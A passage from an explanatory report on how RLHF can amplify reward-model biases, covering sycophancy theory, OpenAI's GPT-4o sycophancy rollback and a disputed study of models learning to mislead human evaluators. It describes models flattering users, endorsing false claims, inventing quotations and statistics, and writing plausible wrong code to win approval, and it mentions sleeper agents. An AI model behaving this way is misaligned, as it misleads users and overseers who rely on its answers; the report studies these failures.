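The reward models and people both strongly favoured list formatting, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models favoured agreement with the user no more often than people did, though often on different pairs. Chatbots acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

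Part of the bias was already in the labels. When only one of two answers in the training data used list formatting, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that became a strong one in the reward models. By the definitions used here, the bias towards lists looks inherited, while the bias towards jargon looks amplified, even before anyone optimises a language model against the score. The comparison isn't exact, because different people labelled the training data and judged the test pairs. The rewritten answers may also have made each feature more noticeable.

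Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and agreement with the user, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Penalising a feature because it looks superficial can therefore make a reward model match people's preferences less closely.

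### What human parity can excuse

The human-parity defence is weak when a failure comes from exploiting the reward model's own errors. The people who labelled the Reddit summaries rejected the over-optimised model's output, so they did not share its mistake. A human writer paid according to the reward model's score would probably also learn to exploit it, but that only shows that the score is a bad way to pay anyone. Developers chose that score, and a person asked for a good summary would have no reason to exploit it. The defence is stronger where the reward model and people share a bias, as with list formatting, although optimisation may still make lists far more common than people would.

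People can catch the reward model's own errors, but only if they examine the optimised outputs. They can easily find common failures, such as bad summaries, but may miss rare ones. If an agent exploits an extreme error once in 100,000 outputs, a person who reads 1,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

When people find such errors, developers can correct the reward model by adding those people's verdicts to its training data. This would have helped with the Pong agent, but not with the robot hand. As corrections bring the reward model closer to its judges, more of the errors left for training to exploit are the judges' own.

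## Sycophancy: a human preference that training strengthens

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its user where a good answer would disagree. Some sycophancy is inherited, because people do this too and a model that imitates their writing will copy it. Sycophancy beyond the human rate is amplified rather than created only if people's ratings of ordinary answers already favour agreement and training strengthens that preference. The evidence on both points is mixed.

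Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates a claim it should have corrected or qualified. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate measures: how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, which is plainly an error; how often it mirrors the user's opinions, which may not be; and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image.

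### What human ratings reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of the problem, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 27%. Models that could correctly name a poem's author often went along with a user who named someone else.

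To find out whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant.

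Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. The effects were small, with no feature changing the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels, and matching someone's preferences can mean giving them what they asked for.

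In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with each of 266 misconceptions, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. The reward model for Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That figure mostly reflects a preference for a polished paragraph over one short sentence. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

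Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of sycophantic answers and explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether a persuasive falsehood can fool a judge than of whether people like being agreed with.

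Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts (best-of-N sampling) made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about a poem. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

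Later work suggests that much of the preference for agreement is harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
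|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on their own prompts) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, when raters should prefer agreement. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, so the problem remains. The problem depends heavily on who does the rating and what they rate.

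### How a small preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. They start from the usual objective in RLHF, which is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model.

Here β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the KL penalty weaker. If Q(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and r(y) is its reward, then the best possible trained model gives that answer with probability

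P(y) = Q(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this ideal form just reweights the answers that the base model already gives. High-scoring answers gain probability and low-scoring answers lose it.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer has some unwanted property and 0 otherwise. The trained model's rate of that property, minus the base model's rate, is

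Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward. If the base model shows the behaviour with probability p, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the property and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model nearly always corrects the user, so training at moderate pressure has little sycophancy to work with. Best-of-N follows the same pattern, with a power of each answer's rank in place of e^(βr).

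When β is small, only the mean reward gap matters. This is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If this gap is positive, a little optimisation increases sycophancy.

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the labellers. Reward models are usually built on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that a labeller prefers one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic, B, as the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer, taken over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, B equals the mean reward gap.

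Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The base model has only two answers, agreeing 20% of the time and correcting the user 80% of the time. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45. The last column shows what happens if labellers prefer agreement only 45% of the time.

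| β | Model agrees, if labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time | Model agrees, if labellers prefer agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

At β = 5, for example, e^(βr) is 2.73 for the agreeing answer if we set the correcting answer's reward to zero. Z is then 0.2 × 2.73 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.35, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.73 − 1) = 0.28. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of about 21 percentage points. A slight labeller bias, such as favouring agreement 55% of the time, can lead to a trained model that agrees almost every time.

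### Why a majority for agreement isn't enough

With more than two answers, labellers can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that penalises it on average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are polite, and labellers prefer them to corrections 60% of the time. The other 10% are grovelling, and labellers prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons. But B, the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light optimisation would make agreement rarer.

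Stronger optimisation can also reverse training's effect on sycophancy, because e^(βr) gives rare, very high scores more weight as β grows. In an example based on one by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement therefore has the higher average score, at 1 compared with 0.03 for corrections. If the base model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 36% of the time at β = 1, but only 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, because the few high-scoring corrections become much more likely. Similarly, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores could make the model more sycophantic at high β, even if corrections score higher on average.

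Real labellers' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still positive if B is larger than ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting labellers' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and all the relevant probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This condition is demanding, because even with an average error of two percentage points and δ = 0.1, B has to exceed 0.22, and the 55% preference in the first example is too weak to meet it.

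Shapira and colleagues also consider two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. A labeller may prefer a supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and reward the answer that seems right. They conjecture that if the second reason matters a lot, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

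### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions in which the user either made a mistaken suggestion or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

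On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not help. On the other 60–70%, corrections scored higher on average, so according to the theory, light optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

The experimenters then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

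The best-of-N result follows partly from the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning drafts. But it does show that a gap measured on answers written to instructions predicts what happens to another model's ordinary answers. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no real mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

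### A penalty that stops the growth

If developers can't remove the bias from their ratings, they can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that leaves the model no more sycophantic than it was before. Among all models that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. For each prompt, the penalty that produces it is

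λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)).

In the two-answer example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the labellers' preference, so the model still agrees 20% of the time for any β. When the reward already favours correction overall, λ is zero and training is unchanged.

The penalty removes the amplified part of the failure and leaves the inherited part. If people in the model's position would also agree 20% of the time, the human-parity defence can justify that 20% but not an increase to 65%.

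Shapira and colleagues proved these results but did not train a model with the penalty. Working out a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest using one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Developers would still need to recognise those prompts and detect agreement reliably. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer leaves out an awkward fact, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no real training run has.

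### Does optimisation only amplify?

Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and that the biases must therefore come from the learned reward. This is correct in their model, where reweighting can't produce an answer that the base model would never give. If answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them have the same distribution of scores, no amount of pressure changes how often the model agrees.

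But a reward model can have a bias that the people who trained it don't. One appendix gives an example with four possible answers where the labellers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The labellers favour agreement, with B at about 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model slightly favours correction. If we swap the labels on the two kinds of answer, the labellers favour correction and the reward model favours agreement. A little training with that reward model would then make the AI more sycophantic, against the labellers' wishes.

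The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may have good reason to reward agreement, because most users in a dataset happen to be right, but the model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. It could then endorse false claims even though no rater ever endorsed one. They did not train models on the ratings to test this.

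Shapira and colleagues also use "create" more narrowly than this report does. A language model gives almost every possible output some probability, so in their sense training amplified almost every failure that this report calls created. The persuasive errors in the earlier best-of-N example satisfy their covariance condition as easily as sycophancy does, so the condition predicts whether a behaviour will grow but can't distinguish amplified failures from created ones.

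### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

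OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and was brief. It said the company had meant to make the model's personality more intuitive but had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In a second, more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations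 had made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation fits the covariance theory well, because a change in the weights can reverse the mean reward gap without any rater changing their mind. Suppose corrections score 0.3 higher than agreement on the primary signal, but 0.5 lower on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 10%, corrections earn 0.22 more combined reward than agreement. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, corrections earn 0.02 less. OpenAI gave no such figures and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

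OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before the release. Results on its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The model had also been trained on thumbs ratings, so the trial was not fully independent of the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

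The episode suggests that people can approve of individual answers and still object to a model that gives such answers all the time. If so, the judges partly recognized the failure, but OpenAI asked them about it in the wrong way. Researchers have examined this problem more closely by training models directly on users' reactions.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials go well. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites the GPT-5 technical report as documenting a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. This signal is similar in purpose to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived.

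### Measurements in 2026

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A language model graded the answers, and it matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples. The messages came from invented users and were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary use. The study also had no human comparison, so we can't use it to say which models do worse than people.

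The low end of the range shows that developers can nearly eliminate inappropriate agreement on a demanding test. This weakens any claim that sycophancy is an unavoidable result of learning from people. The models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

The same researchers also saw sycophancy increase during training that used AI judges instead of people. They searched a large list of desirable values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude then wrote a scoring guide for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

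They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against judges that used these guides, and other copies against judges whose guides favoured the opposite of each value. After 10 training steps, the first group's rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher than the second group's. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

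This is direct evidence that sycophancy can grow with optimisation pressure when the reward favours it, but the effect was modest. Models trained on the selected values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge, so most of the sycophancy had some other source. Of 20 values the researchers picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

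A larger effect appeared without further training. Many chatbots now keep a profile of the user and read it before they answer. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.

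The models were the same in both conditions, so optimisation pressure can't explain the increase between them, although earlier training may have taught the models to use a profile in this way. People may also find it harder to contradict someone they know. To find out whether the models are merely copying that habit, researchers would have to give human advisers the same profiles and messages and count how often the advisers agree.

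## Do models trained with human feedback learn to mislead? A disputed experiment

Much of the evidence about what RLHF rewards comes from experiments that use a reward model or another AI as the judge. Wen and colleagues instead paid 45 people to check outputs from language models before and after RLHF. As mentioned earlier, these evaluators accepted more errors after RLHF. Three other researchers later reviewed the code and concluded that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result.

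Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). It occurs when training makes a model better at misleading people, not just a reward model, even though its developers did nothing to steer it that way. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, where researchers intentionally produce a misleading model to study it. For example, one group had fine-tuned "sleeper agents", models that write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would have a similar effect by itself. The later dispute is largely about whether their RLHF was ordinary.

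### How the experiment worked

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). Wen and colleagues cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises, and the model had to write a solution in Python.

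For reading, the researchers started with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from earlier research. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, another model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,148 correct programs. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train these models on one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments for answers to such questions. These people had no time limit.
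- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, a substitute for the evaluators' habits described earlier.

The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired more people for both groups, but dropped those who did badly in a trial, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct verdicts to encourage effort.

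The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had written an output. The evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

### What the evaluators accepted

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
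|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, to keep the comparison fair.

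These figures also give a rough estimate of how many more errors got past the evaluators. Their error rate is the share of outputs they wrongly approved plus the share they wrongly rejected. Approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. Adding the two quantities and halving the result therefore gives

wrongly approved share = (error rate + approval − correctness) / 2.

Assuming correctness stayed the same, the share of all outputs that evaluators wrongly approved rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the share they wrongly rejected also rose, by about 5 points, so those evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, not just more trusting.

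The evaluators put in at least as much effort on the trained model's output. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes before and after RLHF. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The rise in individual evaluators' error rates was statistically significant in all three settings, but barely so for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

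### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, the evidence was more believable, and the mistakes in reasoning were harder to notice. In one case, the RLHF-trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

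In programming, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had more complicated control flow and were less often split into small, readable functions. Evaluators often began by looking for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them.

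Some of these programs may really have been better. Wen and colleagues give full test results for four pairs of wrong programs. In two pairs, the trained model's program passed more tests than the original model's, and in the other two it passed fewer. An evaluator who approves a wrong program is still mistaken, but the mistake is less serious if the program works on more inputs.

Here "mislead" describes the effect on people and doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive them. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their model. They concluded that detection methods tested on models deliberately trained to mislead (I-Sophistry) may not work on models that learn to mislead unintentionally (U-Sophistry).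 A simple explanation is that a sleeper agent has learned when to write bad code, whereas a model rewarded for passing two easy tests may have no internal signal that its program is wrong.

To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models on the true reward, R*, which measures only correctness. Evaluators then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated on the programming questions, but often chose "unsure" on the reading questions because the reward gave the model no incentive to explain its answers well.

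This comparison suggests that whether reinforcement learning misleads people depends on the reward. But it can't show whether the imperfect rewards had the same kind of flaws as human judgement.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they set out to extend the study to AI feedback but ended up questioning its setup. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and published them in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

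They first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and got the same pattern in training, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The original study's model chose "B" 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known.

When Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that the model in training had received only the beginning of each story. The code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was necessary, but not nearly this much. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. A model that answered every answerable question correctly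 and guessed on the others would score only about 56% or 57%, unless it could pick up clues from the wording of the answers.

During reinforcement learning, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real or whether it supported the answer. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story.

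Training therefore gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, and inventing evidence lowered its reward only when the invention sounded implausible. Chandna and colleagues regard both problems as major bugs and complain that the original paper doesn't mention them. An appendix to that paper does leave the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so few readers would have noticed the problem.

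### What changed after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes to the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the reward model and the model in training the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then justifying its choice.

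The new prompts also describe a check that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word and unverified if it doesn't. The reward model is instructed not to trust unverified quotations. This safeguard is sensible, but the original evaluators didn't have it, and it discourages one of the main tactics in the original study.

| Version of the reading experiment | Accuracy before and after training | Accuracy fell while training reward rose? |
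|---|---|---|
| Original setup | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| New model, new prompts and full stories | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and prompts, but stories missing or cut as before | Stayed close to guessing | No |

The last row is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a setup to find out what it contributed. Accuracy rose well above guessing only when the model and the reward model had the full text, so the missing stories clearly lowered accuracy. This is the strongest result in the re-examination because it shows that much of the original model's failure to improve came from the setup rather than from RLHF in general.

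The ablation is less helpful in explaining why reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as training reward rising while accuracy falls. Their summary attributes it entirely to the missing and shortened stories, but it did not return when they put those problems back, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it. They didn't test these two changes separately, but they argue, fairly, that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible.

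Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than U-Sophistry, which occurs when people approve more answers without more of them being correct, even if accuracy doesn't fall. In the ablation, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the model may still have learned to write more persuasive arguments for its guesses. Only human evaluators could have settled this, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

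A similar question remains open for the repaired model, because it still got 28% of its answers wrong and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. If evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, as they did with the original task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers would fall from about 21% of all answers to 18%. Users would be slightly better off overall, although each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

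Chandna and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They reran one of the three settings, where a single run with full stories took eight powerful processors about three days. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense programs that are hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

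They also accept that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they are unsure how much of it happens in standard RLHF with paid annotators, and they think the original study probably exaggerates the effect.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply included in the forum version of the re-examination, the original researchers say they deliberately built the flaws into the reward to simulate flawed supervision. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In their view, using a reward that is easy to exploit doesn't by itself count as intentionally producing bad behaviour, because human preference models in general are easy to exploit.

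They defend the missing story as realistic. People with limited time can't check a long article every time an AI makes a claim about it. Earlier studies of AI debate also used judges who couldn't read the whole passage. They defend the shortened stories by pointing out that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. They agree that OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but expect that many other companies don't.

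Chandna and colleagues had already answered the point about earlier studies. The judges in those studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer, while the reward models in the disputed experiment had only the argument.

The reply also makes a weaker claim than the original paper. Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline in which misleading behaviour emerged naturally. In the reply, they describe the work as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. They say intentionality is a spectrum and still consider the deception unintended. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the setup is typical of how developers train models.

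### Is a judge without the evidence realistic?

The reply is right that people often rate answers without checking the sources. Even the evaluators in the study couldn't read everything, because they had three minutes and a 3,800-word passage takes around 16 minutes to read at about 240 words a minute.

But even a hurried person can check something, and occasional checks can make inventing evidence a bad strategy. Suppose an honest argument for a guessed answer wins approval 50% of the time, while an argument with an invented quotation wins 70% of the time if nobody checks it and never if someone does. Inventing the quotation then wins approval more often only if the judge checks fewer than two in seven such arguments (about 29%). A reward model that can't see the story never checks, so it represents the most careless kind of human judge.

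The shortened stories matter because they took away the model's honest alternative to inventing quotations. If a model has read the whole story and can win approval 80% of the time with a correct answer and a real quotation, it gains nothing by inventing one, even if nobody checks. This holds only if the judge favors correct, well-supported answers, and a reward model without the story has little basis for favoring them. The model's missing evidence and the reward model's missing evidence therefore each make the other more harmful.

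The reward model wasn't given the story, which is best seen as an exaggerated version of a real human weakness. The shortened input to the model being trained is much closer to a bug, because developers who wanted correct answers would give it the text the questions were about. They would normally avoid training on questions that truncation makes impossible to answer, though truncation itself may be common.

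However, models often face questions they can't answer for other reasons, such as when a problem is too hard or depends on facts they never learned. If judges approve confident answers more often than admissions of ignorance, training can still teach a model to make its guesses convincing. The reading experiment is reasonable evidence about this situation, but weak evidence about what RLHF does when a model can find the right answer and a judge can recognise it.

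### Later experiments with AI judges

No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study. Several later experiments test parts of the argument, mostly with AI judges.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed the problem of missing evidence by using school mathematics problems, which contained everything a judge needed to work out the answer. Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using language models as judges. The judges saw each problem and proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right.

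The judges still accepted more and more wrong answers. One judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's test answers at first and 91% by the end, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The judge that was hardest to fool went from accepting 47% to accepting 58%, while accuracy stayed at 33%. Typical wrong answers were fluent solutions with one mistake. In one, every step was correct until the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

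Wang also trained both models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so its failure to improve under the AI judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even with this reward, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have had other causes. The judges had to answer "yes" or "no" without first writing out any reasoning, and the training had no KL penalty. Developers who use stronger judges and a KL penalty might see a smaller effect.

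Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained through self-play. Using a stronger judge or several judges didn't remove the errors, but requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's cut its false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge had been able to recognize wrong answers, but plausible solutions had led it to approve them. Committing to an answer first might also help hurried people on questions they can answer themselves, but it offers little help on questions they can't.

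*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's language before and after RLHF. The share of its responses that received the top rating rose to more than 80%. When tested as a marketplace assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with technically true statements). This supports the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language, but the study didn't directly measure whether people become worse at spotting wrong answers.

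Together, these experiments make it less likely that misleading arguments arise only when a judge lacks the evidence. We can't infer from them how often people would be fooled, because a small language model that must answer immediately may have very different weaknesses from a person who has three minutes and access to a story.

### What kind of failure the study found

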